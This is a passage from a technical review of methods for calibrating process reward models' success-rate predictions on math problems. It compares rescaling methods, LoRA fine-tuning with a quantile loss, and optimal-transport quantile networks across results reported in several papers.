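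None of this shows that 100 labels, or 100 questions, would be enough to fine-tune a verifier on success rates. The nearest evidence on training set size comes from Li and colleagues, who trained a verifier on random subsets of their 565,000 solutions. Training on a quarter of the solutions came moderately close to the performance of training on all of them, and they attributed the plateau more to noisy labels than to a lack of data. However, they measured how well the verifier detects wrong steps, and a quarter of the collection is still 141,000 solutions. They also sampled solutions rather than questions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of fewer solutions from the effect of fewer questions.

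Choosing solutions that mixed correct and incorrect steps gave better results, and with a refined version of this rule, 10% of the data matched the results from the full dataset. *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation* (Han, Buntine and Shareghi, 2026) likewise uses uncertainty to construct training data more efficiently.

Selection of this kind is risky for a calibration set because choosing entries by their labels changes the frequencies that calibration is supposed to match. In the full collection, 3.6% of the steps are labelled as errors, compared with 11% in a quarter chosen to favour mixed solutions. A verifier that learned its probabilities from that quarter would tend to expect errors about three times as often as they occur. Choosing questions for variety before seeing any results is safe, as long as the mix still resembles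 the problems the verifier will be used on.

### A new generator needs new labels

*SCAN* (2025), a study of noise in rollout labels, attributes many wrong step labels to the limits of the model that writes the continuations. For calibration, the label should reflect those limits, which makes it specific to that model.

Park and colleagues don't say outright whether they fitted a separate verifier for each generator, but their results imply that they did. When they used the verifier's score for the bare question to decide how many solutions to sample, the uncalibrated verifier gave the same average number for all six generators, as any single verifier would. After calibration, the average on MATH500 differed between generators, from 15 solutions for Qwen-2.5-7B to 41 for Llama-3.2-1B. Ma and colleagues say they did a separate training run for each pairing of a generator with a PRM.

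Someone who switches to a new generator can keep the questions and the answer key, but has to generate another 640,000 rollouts and fine-tune again. The six generators together need about 3.8 million rollouts. Switching to a different PRM takes less compute, because the measured success rates don't depend on which verifier scores the prefixes.

A calibration set of finished answers is easier to reuse with a new model than one of partial answers, because whether a finished answer is correct doesn't depend on which model might have continued it. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted their correction to answers from four models and applied it to a fifth, Qwen3-1.7B, without collecting new labels. However, a new model's mistakes may still be harder to spot.

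Calibration needs far fewer rollouts if the verifier only has to judge questions before any solution steps are written. The 8 solutions per question then serve as the 8 rollouts, so 500 questions require 4,000 generated solutions instead of 640,000 rollouts. But this gives only 500 labelled inputs, which is plenty for fitting a two-parameter correction and very little for retraining a seven-billion-parameter model.

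## How far does rescaling the scores with a few parameters get?

Correcting a verifier's scores without changing the verifier itself takes the least compute of any use of a calibration set. A function is fitted to turn each raw score into a better-calibrated one, then applied to every later score. Four common methods are temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning, all of which are older than language-model verifiers.

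### Four ways to rescale a score

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling work on the logit of a score *s*, which is *z* = ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)). The logit is 0 for a score of 0.5, about 2.2 for 0.9 and about −2.2 for 0.1. The sigmoid σ turns a logit back into a score.

Temperature scaling divides the logit by a single number *T*, the temperature:

$$\hat{s} = \sigma(z/T), \quad T > 0.$$

A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes every score away from it. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, proposed this method for neural networks as a simplified form of Platt scaling, which has a second parameter:

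$$\hat{s} = \sigma(az + b).$$

Here *a* stretches or compresses the logits and *b* shifts them all up or down. Temperature scaling is the special case *a* = 1/*T* and *b* = 0. Both methods usually fit their parameters by minimising the cross-entropy between the new scores and the measured success rates.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score should never get a lower new score. Among all functions *g* that satisfy this, it picks the one that minimises

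$$\sum_i \bigl(g(s_i) - p_i\bigr)^2,$$

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the measured success rate of prefix *i*. The standard algorithm sorts the prefixes by score and looks for neighbours in the wrong order, where the higher score has the lower success rate. It gives both the average of their rates and repeats until no such pair remains.

Histogram binning divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width. It replaces each raw score with the average success rate of the calibration prefixes whose raw scores fell into the same bin.

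The table shows all four methods applied to the six invented prefixes from the first section, with two bins for histogram binning. The best temperature is about 2.05, and the best Platt parameters are about *a* = 0.70 and *b* = −0.60.

| Prefix | Success rate | Raw score | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
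| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| F | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Brier score** | | 0.038 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.023 |

Temperature scaling lowers the scores of A to D but raises E's score, which was already too high. It can't move a score across 0.5, so it can't correct a verifier whose scores are too high overall. Platt scaling can, because of the offset *b*, and its average score matches the average success rate of 0.45.

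Isotonic regression looks nearly perfect in the table only because it was tested on the data it was fitted to. It copied four of the six success rates exactly, including any noise in them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that isotonic regression can correct distortions that Platt scaling can't, but needs more data to avoid overfitting. Histogram binning has an ECE of 0 on these six prefixes with the same two bins, but it gives A and D the same score.

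Temperature scaling never changes the order of scores, and neither does Platt scaling if *a* is positive, so AUROC stays the same. They can still change which solution wins in best-of-N if a solution's score is the average of its step scores. For example, a solution with step scores of 0.99 and 0.50 averages 0.745 and narrowly loses to one with 0.75 and 0.75, which averages 0.750. With a temperature of 2, the averages become 0.70 and 0.63, and the first solution wins.

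Guo and colleagues compared these methods, except two-parameter Platt scaling, on image and text classifiers. One network that sorted images into 100 classes had an ECE of 16.5% before correction. Isotonic regression reduced it to 5.0%, histogram binning to 2.7% and temperature scaling to 1.3%. A more general version of Platt scaling, with about 10,000 parameters for this task, overfitted and raised the ECE to 25.5%. The researchers concluded that simple models correct miscalibration best.

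Those results are less encouraging for verifiers, for two reasons. Guo and colleagues assumed that the calibration and test data came from the same distribution. They also worked mostly with many classes, and with 100 classes a high temperature can lower the network's confidence in its top choice almost to 1%. A PRM typically chooses between two labels, such as "good" and "bad", so raising the temperature can lower a high score only to 50%.

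### One score, two success rates

All four methods compute a new score from the raw score, without using the question or the reasoning steps. Two prefixes with the same raw score therefore always get the same new score.

Suppose a verifier gives 0.9 to two equally large groups of prefixes. Those in one group succeed 90% of the time and those in the other 30%. A rescaling method has to choose one new score *v* for both groups, and the expected squared error is

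$$\tfrac{1}{2}(v - 0.9)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(v - 0.3)^2.$$

This is smallest at *v* = 0.6, which is 0.3 too low for one group and 0.3 too high for the other. The raw score was at least right for the first group. The new score is still perfectly calibrated, because 60% of the cases scored 0.6 succeed.

The same argument gives a limit for any rescaling function *g*. If *m*(*s*) is the average success probability of all prefixes with raw score *s*, then

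$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g(s) - p)^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(g(s) - m(s))^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(p \mid s)\bigr].$$

Rescaling can reduce the first term on the right to 0. The second term is the spread of success probabilities among prefixes with the same score, which is 0.3² = 0.09 in the example. Neither the choice of *g* nor the amount of calibration data affects it.

Whether the rescaled score matches the average success rate also depends on the mix of the two groups. If nine out of ten new prefixes come from the harder group, the average success rate of the new prefixes is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36. The rescaled score is still 0.6, so the ECE rises from 0 to 0.24.

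Fitting a separate function for each group would solve the problem here, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide* points out that a single fit can't capture differences between, say, coding and creative-writing prompts. But separate fits need labels for every group and a way to tell which group a new prompt belongs to. They also don't help with kinds of problems missing from the calibration set.

Groups don't always differ this much. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) cites experiments on multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated within many groups at once. In those experiments, Platt and temperature scaling could compete with more elaborate methods that have theoretical guarantees. A single rescaling function can work well across groups if their errors are similar at each score.

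### Results on harder problems

Park and colleagues compared their fine-tuned verifiers with temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning, but did not test Platt scaling. The simple methods often helped with weak generators such as Llama-3.2-1B, for which most scores on MATH500 need to be lowered, but they typically failed on AIME. Fine-tuning did better for all three PRMs.

Park and colleagues report the errors of the simple methods in charts, without exact numbers. For Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500, the simple methods that helped have Brier scores between the raw score of 0.24 and the fine-tuned score of 0.07. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, fine-tuning lowered the Brier score from 0.41 to 0.07, so rescaling that works poorly leaves a large error that fine-tuning can correct.

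Rescaling works only if prefixes with the same score have similar success rates, in the calibration set and in the test set. They say the verifier must overestimate every case or underestimate every case, which is slightly too strict, since a single temperature can lower high scores and raise low ones.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B fails this requirement when it scores a question before any solution steps are written. It gave most AIME questions a score of at least 0.99, and the attempt counts that Park and colleagues report imply the same for 480 or more of the 500 MATH500 questions. Yet in a single attempt, Qwen-2.5-7B solves 80% of the MATH500 questions and 9% of the AIME questions. Histogram binning fitted to questions like those in MATH500 would put nearly all of both sets into its top bin and predict a success rate of about 80% for each.

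Temperature scaling has another problem on AIME because a raw score above 0.5 stays above 0.5 at any temperature. If the generator has almost no chance of success, each prefix with such a score still has a squared error of at least about 0.25. Platt scaling would avoid this problem, but its offset would be fitted on MATH, where far more attempts succeed.

Qiao and colleagues ran a similar comparison on image-based problems. They trained a PRM on 80% of a large collection and used the remaining 20% for calibration, measuring success rates from 16 rollouts by InternVL3-8B. They then tested on four other benchmarks with the same generator. The table shows the average errors, with Park and colleagues' fine-tuning method in the last row.

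| Correction | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.260 | 0.290 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.237 | 0.280 |
| Histogram binning | 0.279 | 0.297 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.167 | 0.187 |

After each of the three rescaling methods, overestimates still made up about 94% of the Brier score. Qiao and colleagues don't report this PRM's errors without correction, but an uncorrected standard PRM that they trained on the whole collection had an average Brier score of 0.209 and an ECE of 0.257 on the same benchmarks. The two PRMs differ in their training data, so this doesn't prove that rescaling made the scores worse, but it suggests that rescaling helped little or not at all, even though the calibration set was very large.

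### Where two parameters are enough

Agnihotri and Kapoor had much better results with Platt scaling. On ProcessBench, 100 labelled solutions were enough to calibrate the step scores of all three verifiers they tested, including Qwen3.8-27B. The table shows the errors on solutions to other questions from the same benchmark.

| Verifier | AUROC | ECE, no labels | ECE, 100 labels | Brier, 100 labels |
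|---|---|---|---|---|
| FxAI-DM | 0.972 | 0.073 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.954 | not reported | 0.012 | 0.051 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.940 | 0.211 | 0.015 | 0.058 |

All three verifiers have a high AUROC, so correct and incorrect steps rarely share a score, and rescaling rarely gives them the same probability. The calibration and test solutions also come from the same mix of problems, which runs from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions. The ECE pools all of these problems, so scores that are too high for olympiad steps could offset scores that are too low for easy ones. Computing the ECE separately for each source would be a stricter test.

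Agnihotri and Kapoor work at FuturixAI, the company that built FxAI-DM, so someone outside the company needs to confirm FxAI-DM's lead over the other verifiers. The case for Platt scaling depends less on outside confirmation, because the method worked almost as well for two models that FuturixAI did not build.

Rescaling can greatly reduce a large calibration error if the error is mostly a shift in the scores. On the PPE answers, Platt scaling with 100 labels reduced the Skywork preference model's ECE from 0.455 to 0.073. The model's AUROC remained 0.71, so it still often scored wrong answers above right ones.

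The fitted parameters show what kind of error each verifier had. On 1,024 answers to MATH problems, the fit for FxAI-DM was *a* = 1.04 and *b* = −0.56, which is almost a pure shift. It lowers a raw score of 0.9 to 0.85 and 0.5 to 0.36. For Qwen3.8-27B, the fit was *a* = 0.72 and *b* = −0.80, which lowers 0.9 to 0.69. Temperature scaling could not have made either correction, because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged.

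Agnihotri and Kapoor also found that on most benchmarks, retraining FxAI-DM's output layer with the same labels improved little on rescaling its scores with two parameters. Retraining barely helped on PPE, and it lowered the Brier score only from 0.157 to 0.155 on RM-Bench and from 0.328 to 0.318 on JudgeBench. The gain was larger on RewardBench 2, which tests preferences between answers, where the score fell from 0.212 to 0.185.

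So for judging correctness, FxAI-DM's score already contained nearly everything that a new output layer trained on those labels could extract from the activations. This result is specific to FxAI-DM and doesn't apply to Platt scaling in general, since a new output layer did help Qwen3.8-27B.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B appears in both sets of experiments. Its ECE was 0.012 after Platt scaling on ProcessBench, but the other rescaling methods gave poor results on AIME. ProcessBench measures how well it recognises wrong steps, which is what its developers trained it to do. On AIME, it had to predict whether a particular generator would later succeed, using a correction fitted to much easier problems. Rescaling is enough if the score already separates likely successes from likely failures and the new problems resemble the calibration set. Neither condition held when this PRM scored AIME questions before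 the first step.

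## How is the verifier itself fine-tuned to predict success rates?

Fine-tuning changes how the verifier turns text into a score, so unlike rescaling, it can separate two prefixes that have the same raw score. For example, an easy algebra question and an AIME question that both score 0.99 before fine-tuning can have very different scores afterward. Park and colleagues attribute the advantage of fine-tuning to context that a rescaling function never receives, such as the type of question and how far the solution has progressed.

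Fine-tuning starts from an already trained PRM and uses a calibration set of prefixes and their measured success rates. It adds a new output layer, makes small adjustments inside the network, and uses a loss that targets percentiles of the success rate instead of its average.

### Three outputs in place of one

The last layer of a typical PRM produces two numbers, *z*<sub>1</sub> for "good" and *z*<sub>0</sub> for "bad". The softmax function converts them into the probability of "good", which is the PRM's score:

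$$s = \frac{\exp(z_1)}{\exp(z_1)+\exp(z_0)} = \sigma(z_1-z_0).$$

The score depends only on the difference between the two numbers, so a single output with a sigmoid can reproduce it. Park and colleagues use three such outputs, for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the success rate. They initialize all three with the old weights for "good" minus the old weights for "bad". Before training, each output therefore equals the old score, so a prefix that the PRM scored 0.9 has all three percentiles at 0.9. Training then only has to correct an existing score, which is much easier with 500 questions than learning to judge mathematics from random weights.

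With a given generator, a prefix has only one success probability, so the percentiles describe the verifier's uncertainty about that number. In a large group of prefixes that the verifier can't distinguish but that have different success probabilities, a tenth would have probabilities below the 10th percentile, and four fifths would have probabilities between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

### Which weights change

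Retraining all seven billion parameters on 500 questions would invite overfitting. Park and colleagues use LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which freezes a weight matrix *W* and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + c\,BA.$$

If *W* is a *d* × *k* matrix, then *B* is *d* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *k*. The constant *c* scales the correction, and *r* is its rank. *B* normally starts at zero, so at first the correction changes nothing.

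Park and colleagues chose a very low rank of 2. In Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a 3,584 × 3,584 query matrix has 12.8 million entries, but *A* and *B* together have only 14,336. They set the scaling factor, which determines *c*, to 32, and dropout, which randomly switches off part of the correction's input during training, to 10%.

The fine-tuning applies LoRA to the output head and to the query and value matrices in every fourth layer. These matrices are part of attention, which lets each position in the text draw on earlier positions. The query matrix helps determine which positions to draw on, and the value matrix helps determine what to take from them. The PRM has 28 layers, so seven of them change, and their attention matrices have about 160,000 trainable numbers in total.

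The paper is inconsistent about which weights are trained. According to its introduction, training optimises only the new output layer, but an appendix gives the LoRA settings above. The appendix is more specific, so it is probably the better guide to what Park and colleagues ran. But the appendix also states that a single pass through the network gives both the original and fine-tuned scores, which would be true only if training left the layers before the output unchanged. LoRA corrections in the attention layers alter everything computed after them, so the original score would need a second pass through most of the network.

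The three new outputs alone have about 11,000 weights and can only recombine information that the PRM already computes. Ma and colleagues trained only outputs like these for their baseline, a single linear layer on the PRM's internal activations that predicts 11 percentiles instead of three. Their results for "quantile regression" therefore don't test the LoRA version.

### Why the loss produces a percentile

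Let *r* be the output for the percentile β, written as a fraction, and let *p̃* be a prefix's measured success rate. The quantile loss is

$$\ell_\beta(r,\tilde p) = \beta\,\max(0,\ \tilde p - r) + (1-\beta)\,\max(0,\ r-\tilde p).$$

The first term penalizes predictions that are too low, and the second penalizes predictions that are too high. For errors of the same size, the two penalties are equal at β = 0.5, while at β = 0.1 the penalty for an overestimate is nine times that for an underestimate. Park and colleagues average the loss over their three outputs.

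To see where this loss is smallest, take a group of prefixes that look alike to the verifier and so get the same *r*. Let *F*(*r*) be the share of them with a measured rate below *r*. Raising *r* by a tiny amount δ adds (1 − β)δ to the loss for each of these prefixes and takes βδ off the loss for each of the others. The average loss changes by

$$\delta\,\bigl[(1-\beta)F(r) - \beta(1-F(r))\bigr] = \delta\,\bigl[F(r)-\beta\bigr].$$

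Raising *r* reduces the loss while *F*(*r*) is below β and increases it once *F*(*r*) is above β. The loss is therefore lowest where a share β of the measured rates lies below *r*, which is the definition of the percentile.

Suppose five prefixes that look alike have success rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. The table gives the total loss over all five for different predictions, with the lowest value in each column in bold.

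| Prediction | Loss, β = 0.1 | Loss, β = 0.5 | Loss, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **0.22** | 1.10 | 1.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | **0.65** | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 1.27 | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.90 | **0.18** |

The three outputs would settle at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Training with squared error or cross-entropy would instead give the average, 0.54.

The same weights make three outputs that start out equal diverge. Suppose all three are at 0.9 and the prefix succeeded in 2 of 8 rollouts. The label of 0.25 pulls the 10th-percentile output down with a weight of 0.9, the median with 0.5 and the 90th-percentile output with 0.1. A label of 1 pulls them up with weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Over many prefixes with mixed results, the 10th-percentile output falls and the 90th-percentile output stays high.

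### Why a low percentile suits sampling decisions

Park and colleagues want to use the prediction to decide how many solutions to sample. An underestimate only wastes some computation, while an overestimate can end sampling before the generator finds a correct answer.

An average doesn't protect against the second error. A generator with success rate *p* needs 1/*p* attempts on average to get its first correct answer. For the five prefixes in the table, the average rate of 0.54 suggests about two attempts, but the hardest prefix needs ten. Using the 10th percentile, 0.1, allows ten attempts for every prefix, which is enough for the hardest and too many for the other four. In general, if the 10th percentile is accurate, at least nine out of ten prefixes are as easy as predicted or easier.

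The trained verifier's output only approximates the percentile, even on problems like those in the calibration set, so Park and colleagues' theoretical guarantee includes a further correction from held-out data.

### What eight rollouts do to the percentiles

The training labels are success rates measured from eight rollouts, so the verifier learns to predict percentiles of these noisy measurements rather than of the underlying success probabilities.

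If a set of prefixes all have a success probability of exactly 0.5, and a verifier predicts this perfectly, it has no uncertainty left and its three outputs should all be 0.5. But each label is the fraction of eight rollouts that are correct, which still varies from prefix to prefix. The chance of at most one success in eight is 9/256, or 3.5%, and the chance of at most two is 37/256, or 14.5%, so the 10th percentile of the labels is 2/8 = 0.25. By symmetry, the 90th is 0.75. The loss therefore trains this verifier to report a range from 0.25 to 0.75 that consists entirely of measurement noise.

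The table repeats the calculation for other success probabilities.

| True success probability | 10th percentile of labels | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.875 | 1 | 1 |

The 10th percentile is 0 whenever the chance of eight failures, (1 − *p*)<sup>8</sup>, is at least 10%, which holds for every success probability up to 0.25. A prefix that succeeds one time in five therefore has the same target, 0, as one that never succeeds. For sampling, this error is on the safe side, but it uses more samples than necessary and removes the distinctions among hard problems that an adaptive method needs.

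The median is 0 whenever (1 − *p*)<sup>8</sup> is at least 50%, which holds for success probabilities up to about 0.083. This affects the reported calibration error because Park and colleagues use the median as the single prediction when they measure it. On AIME, most generators succeed less than 10% of the time, so a verifier can also get a low error simply by predicting values close to 0.

Park and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that more rollouts would reduce the distortion. With 64 per prefix, the 10th percentile of the estimated success rate rises from 0.25 to about 0.42 when the true probability is 0.5, and the median estimate is 0 only when the true probability is below about 0.011. But the calibration set would take eight times as many rollouts.

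The median and the average would differ even with perfect labels. Suppose 70% of a group of similar-looking prefixes have no chance of success and the other 30% succeed half the time. The average success probability is 0.15, which is the calibrated score, but the median is 0. For an easy group in which 70% always succeed and 30% succeed half the time, the average is 0.85 and the median is 1. The median therefore underestimates success on hard problems and overestimates it on easy ones.

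A squared-error loss would have trained the PRM to predict the average directly. Park and colleagues don't report results for a PRM fine-tuned with that loss, so their experiments show only the combined effect of fine-tuning and the quantile loss.

### Results on MATH500

The table shows the errors of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B before and after fine-tuning, with the median output as the prediction.

| Generator | Brier: before | after | ECE: before | after | ACE: before | after |
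|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.241 | 0.069 | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.279 | 0.184 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.205 | 0.121 | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.237 | 0.188 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.161 | 0.089 | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.131 | 0.109 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.154 | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.155 | 0.146 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.148 | 0.083 | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.110 | 0.113 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.101 | 0.082 | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.098 | 0.123 |

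The Brier score and ECE fall for all six generators, but by very different amounts. The Brier score falls by 71% for Llama-3.2-1B, by 41% to 45% for Llama-3.1-8B and the two R1 models, and by less than 20% for the two Qwen-2.5 models. The Qwen-2.5 models are closely related to the models that produced the PRM's original labels, so there was probably a smaller gap between generators to correct. That doesn't explain why Qwen-2.5-1.5B has the largest Brier score of the six after fine-tuning.

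For most generators, fine-tuning did more than lower every score by the same amount. Subtracting a constant from all scores can reduce the Brier score by at most the square of the average error, and the average error can't exceed the ECE. For R1-Qwen-7B, the ECE was 0.110, so the limit is 0.110², or about 0.012, while fine-tuning reduced the Brier score by 0.065. For Llama-3.2-1B, the limit is 0.078 and the reduction was 0.172. A constant shift could have come close to matching fine-tuning only for Qwen-2.5-1.5B, where the limit is 0.024 and the reduction was 0.027.

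Individual predictions are still often far off after fine-tuning. The typical error, measured as the square root of the Brier score, is between 0.26 and 0.36, compared with between 0.32 and 0.49 before. Measurement noise from using eight rollouts adds at most 0.031 to any Brier score, so most of the remaining error comes from the predictions themselves.

Park and colleagues describe the errors after fine-tuning as approximately unbiased, averaging near zero, but overestimates make up 61% to 84% of the Brier score, depending on the generator. This may be partly because of the use of the median. When most similar-looking prefixes succeed, the median is close to 1, so the few that fail count as large overestimates.

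After fine-tuning, ACE, which gives every score bin equal weight, rises slightly for R1-Qwen-7B and more clearly for Qwen-2.5-7B, but the ACE figures from before fine-tuning are doubtful. They match the ECE figures to four decimal places for all six generators, although the two measures weight the bins differently, and on AIME they differ for every generator. If someone copied the ECE values into the ACE column by mistake, the increases may not exist. If the figures are correct, fine-tuning improved calibration in the score ranges with many prefixes but worsened it in some with few.

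Of the three PRMs, ReasonEval had the best-calibrated raw scores, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had the lowest errors after fine-tuning. The calibration of a PRM's raw scores is therefore a poor guide to how well it can predict success after fine-tuning.

### Why the original score still ranks the solutions

Park and colleagues use the fine-tuned PRM to decide how many solutions to sample and the original PRM to pick the best one. Picking the best solution only requires ranking the solutions correctly, which the original PRM already does well despite its poor calibration. Using it to choose among 64 solutions to each MATH500 problem raised accuracy from 23% for a single attempt to 48% for Llama-3.2-1B, and from 76% to 86% for R1-Qwen-7B.

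Fine-tuning could make the PRM worse at ranking solutions. Unlike Platt scaling, it can change two similar scores by different amounts and reverse their order. The original PRM learned to compare steps from about 1.5 million examples, but fine-tuning revises those comparisons using only 500 questions.

A verifier can greatly reduce its calibration error without getting any better at choosing between solutions, because much of the variation in success rates comes from the difficulty of the question, which is the same for every candidate solution. On the hardest questions, most labels are 0, so training pushes the scores of all partial solutions towards 0 and leaves little difference between them.

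Park and colleagues present using both scores as an option that LoRA makes convenient, since it leaves the original weights intact. They also keep the original ranking so that only the number of samples differs from ordinary best-of-N, which makes the comparison fair. They don't report how well the fine-tuned score would rank solutions on its own, so the case for keeping the original rests on these arguments without a direct comparison.

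## Can a verifier report a whole distribution over success rates?

Park and colleagues' fine-tuned PRM predicts three fixed percentiles of the success rate. Someone who later needs the 25th percentile has to retrain it or interpolate. The outputs can also contradict each other, a problem called quantile crossing, because the quantile loss treats each percentile separately. For example, the PRM could predict 0.6 for the median and 0.5 for the 90th percentile. That would mean that half of all similar prefixes succeed at least 60% of the time, while nine tenths succeed at most 50% of the time.

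Ma and colleagues avoid both problems by leaving the PRM unchanged and training a separate network on its hidden state, the several thousand numbers that the PRM computes for a prefix before scoring it. The network takes the hidden state and any percentile level between 0 and 1, and returns the predicted success rate at that level, which cannot fall as the level rises.

Crossing alone can be fixed much more simply by sorting the predicted percentiles, so that 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5 become 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007) proposed this in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing* and proved that sorting brings a crossed curve closer to the true one. Interpolating between the sorted values gives the percentiles in between. The more elaborate method is therefore worth using only if it predicts better, and Ma and colleagues don't report a comparison with sorted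 percentiles.

### From transport maps to percentiles

Optimal transport is the theory of moving one probability distribution onto another at the lowest total cost, where the cost is usually the squared distance moved. On a line, the cheapest plan keeps everything in order. Suppose two points *a* < *b* have to move to two places *c* < *d*. Sending *a* to *d* and *b* to *c* costs more than keeping the order, by

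$$(a-d)^2+(b-c)^2-(a-c)^2-(b-d)^2 = 2(b-a)(d-c) > 0.$$

The best plan therefore sends each percentile of the source distribution to the same percentile of the target. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) gives the map as

$$T(x) = F_\nu^{-1}\bigl(F_\mu(x)\bigr),$$

where *F*<sub>μ</sub>(*x*) is the share of the source below *x*, and *F*<sub>ν</sub><sup>−1</sup> is the target's quantile function, which turns a percentile level into a value. If the source is uniform between 0 and 1, then *F*<sub>μ</sub>(*x*) = *x*, and the map is exactly the target's quantile function.

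Ma and colleagues describe the source differently, as the PRM's raw scores for a given hidden state. But a PRM calculates its score from its final hidden state, so each state gives only one score. A map can't spread a single point into a distribution, which is why *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) requires a source that puts no probability on any one point. Ma and colleagues query their trained network with percentile levels, so they presumably used a uniform source, although they don't say so.

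To keep the map in order, they use the fact that the slope of a convex function never decreases. Take

$$g(\beta) = 0.2\,\beta + 0.5\max(0,\ \beta - 0.5).$$

Its slope is 0.2 for β below 0.5 and 0.7 above. If we read the slope as a quantile function, half of the similar prefixes succeed 20% of the time and the other half 70%. If the first weight were 0.7 instead of 0.2 and the second were −0.5 instead of 0.5, the slope would fall from 0.7 to 0.2 and the percentiles would cross. Keeping the second weight non-negative prevents this.

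Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, extended the idea to networks with many layers. In the simplest version, each layer calculates

$$z_{k+1} = \max(0,\ W_k z_k + U_k \beta + b_k), \quad W_k \ge 0.$$

*Structure-Preserving Neural Approximation of Convex, Semiconvex, and Quasiconvex Functions* (2026) includes a short proof that the result is convex in β. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and it stays convex after adding a straight line or replacing negative values with 0. Each layer therefore preserves convexity.

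Only β needs this restriction. The network's output can depend on the hidden state in any way, so the curve can have a different shape for every prefix. Ma and colleagues first compress the hidden state with a small network, because feeding in thousands of numbers directly can make training unstable.

The design guarantees that the percentiles are in order, but not that they are accurate or between 0 and 1. Ma and colleagues probably extended their ECE bins slightly beyond that range because percentiles can fall outside it. *Efficient Neural Network Approaches for Conditional Optimal Transport* (2023) also lists as an open question whether such networks can approximate every function that is convex in only some of its inputs.

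Training uses two of these networks, and the slope of the first is the map. The second learns, roughly, to distinguish the mapped values from measured success rates, and the first learns to remove the difference.

### Results on MATH500

Ma and colleagues compared the transport map with their linear quantile head, which predicts 11 percentiles from the same hidden states. The table shows the errors for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

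| Generator | Brier: raw | linear head | transport | ECE: raw | linear head | transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.352 | 0.231 | 0.073 | 0.440 | 0.384 | 0.077 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.323 | 0.217 | 0.201 | 0.388 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.194 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.211 | 0.108 | 0.052 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.245 | 0.174 | 0.140 | 0.283 | 0.048 | 0.131 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.174 | 0.137 | 0.123 | 0.188 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
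| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.084 | 0.171 | 0.087 | 0.028 |

On average, the transport map lowers the raw Brier score by 44%, compared with 25% for the linear head. The map's average quantile loss over the 11 levels is also 37% lower than the linear head's.

These figures probably make the transport map look better than it is. They come mostly from training questions, and a network with several layers can memorise more than a single linear layer can. Even on new questions, the extra layers could explain any advantage, because Ma and colleagues didn't give the quantile head the same depth. They also used the mean of the predicted distribution as the transport map's single prediction but the median for the quantile head. This helps the map on the Brier score, because predicting the mean gives the best expected score, but it doesn't affect the quantile loss.

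The linear head also seems to have trained badly. Its quantile loss for Llama-3.2-1B is 0.177. A head that always output 0 would have a loss of half the average success rate, or about 0.115 if prefixes succeed as often as single attempts do (23%). The linear head therefore did worse than a constant on the loss it was trained to minimise, even though most of the questions it was tested on were also in its training set.

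Park and colleagues' fine-tuned PRM has lower Brier scores than the transport map for all six generators, although they tested it only on new questions. The two papers report different raw errors for the PRM, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that a transport map on a frozen PRM predicts better than fine-tuning.

With weaker PRMs, the transport map sometimes made the estimates worse. For ReasonEval with Qwen-2.5-7B as the generator, the Brier score rose from 0.143 to 0.216 and the ECE from 0.098 to 0.199, while the linear head left the Brier score almost unchanged at 0.142. For Math-Shepherd, the Brier score rose for two of the six generators, from 0.167 to 0.213 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B and from 0.144 to 0.166 for R1-Qwen-7B.

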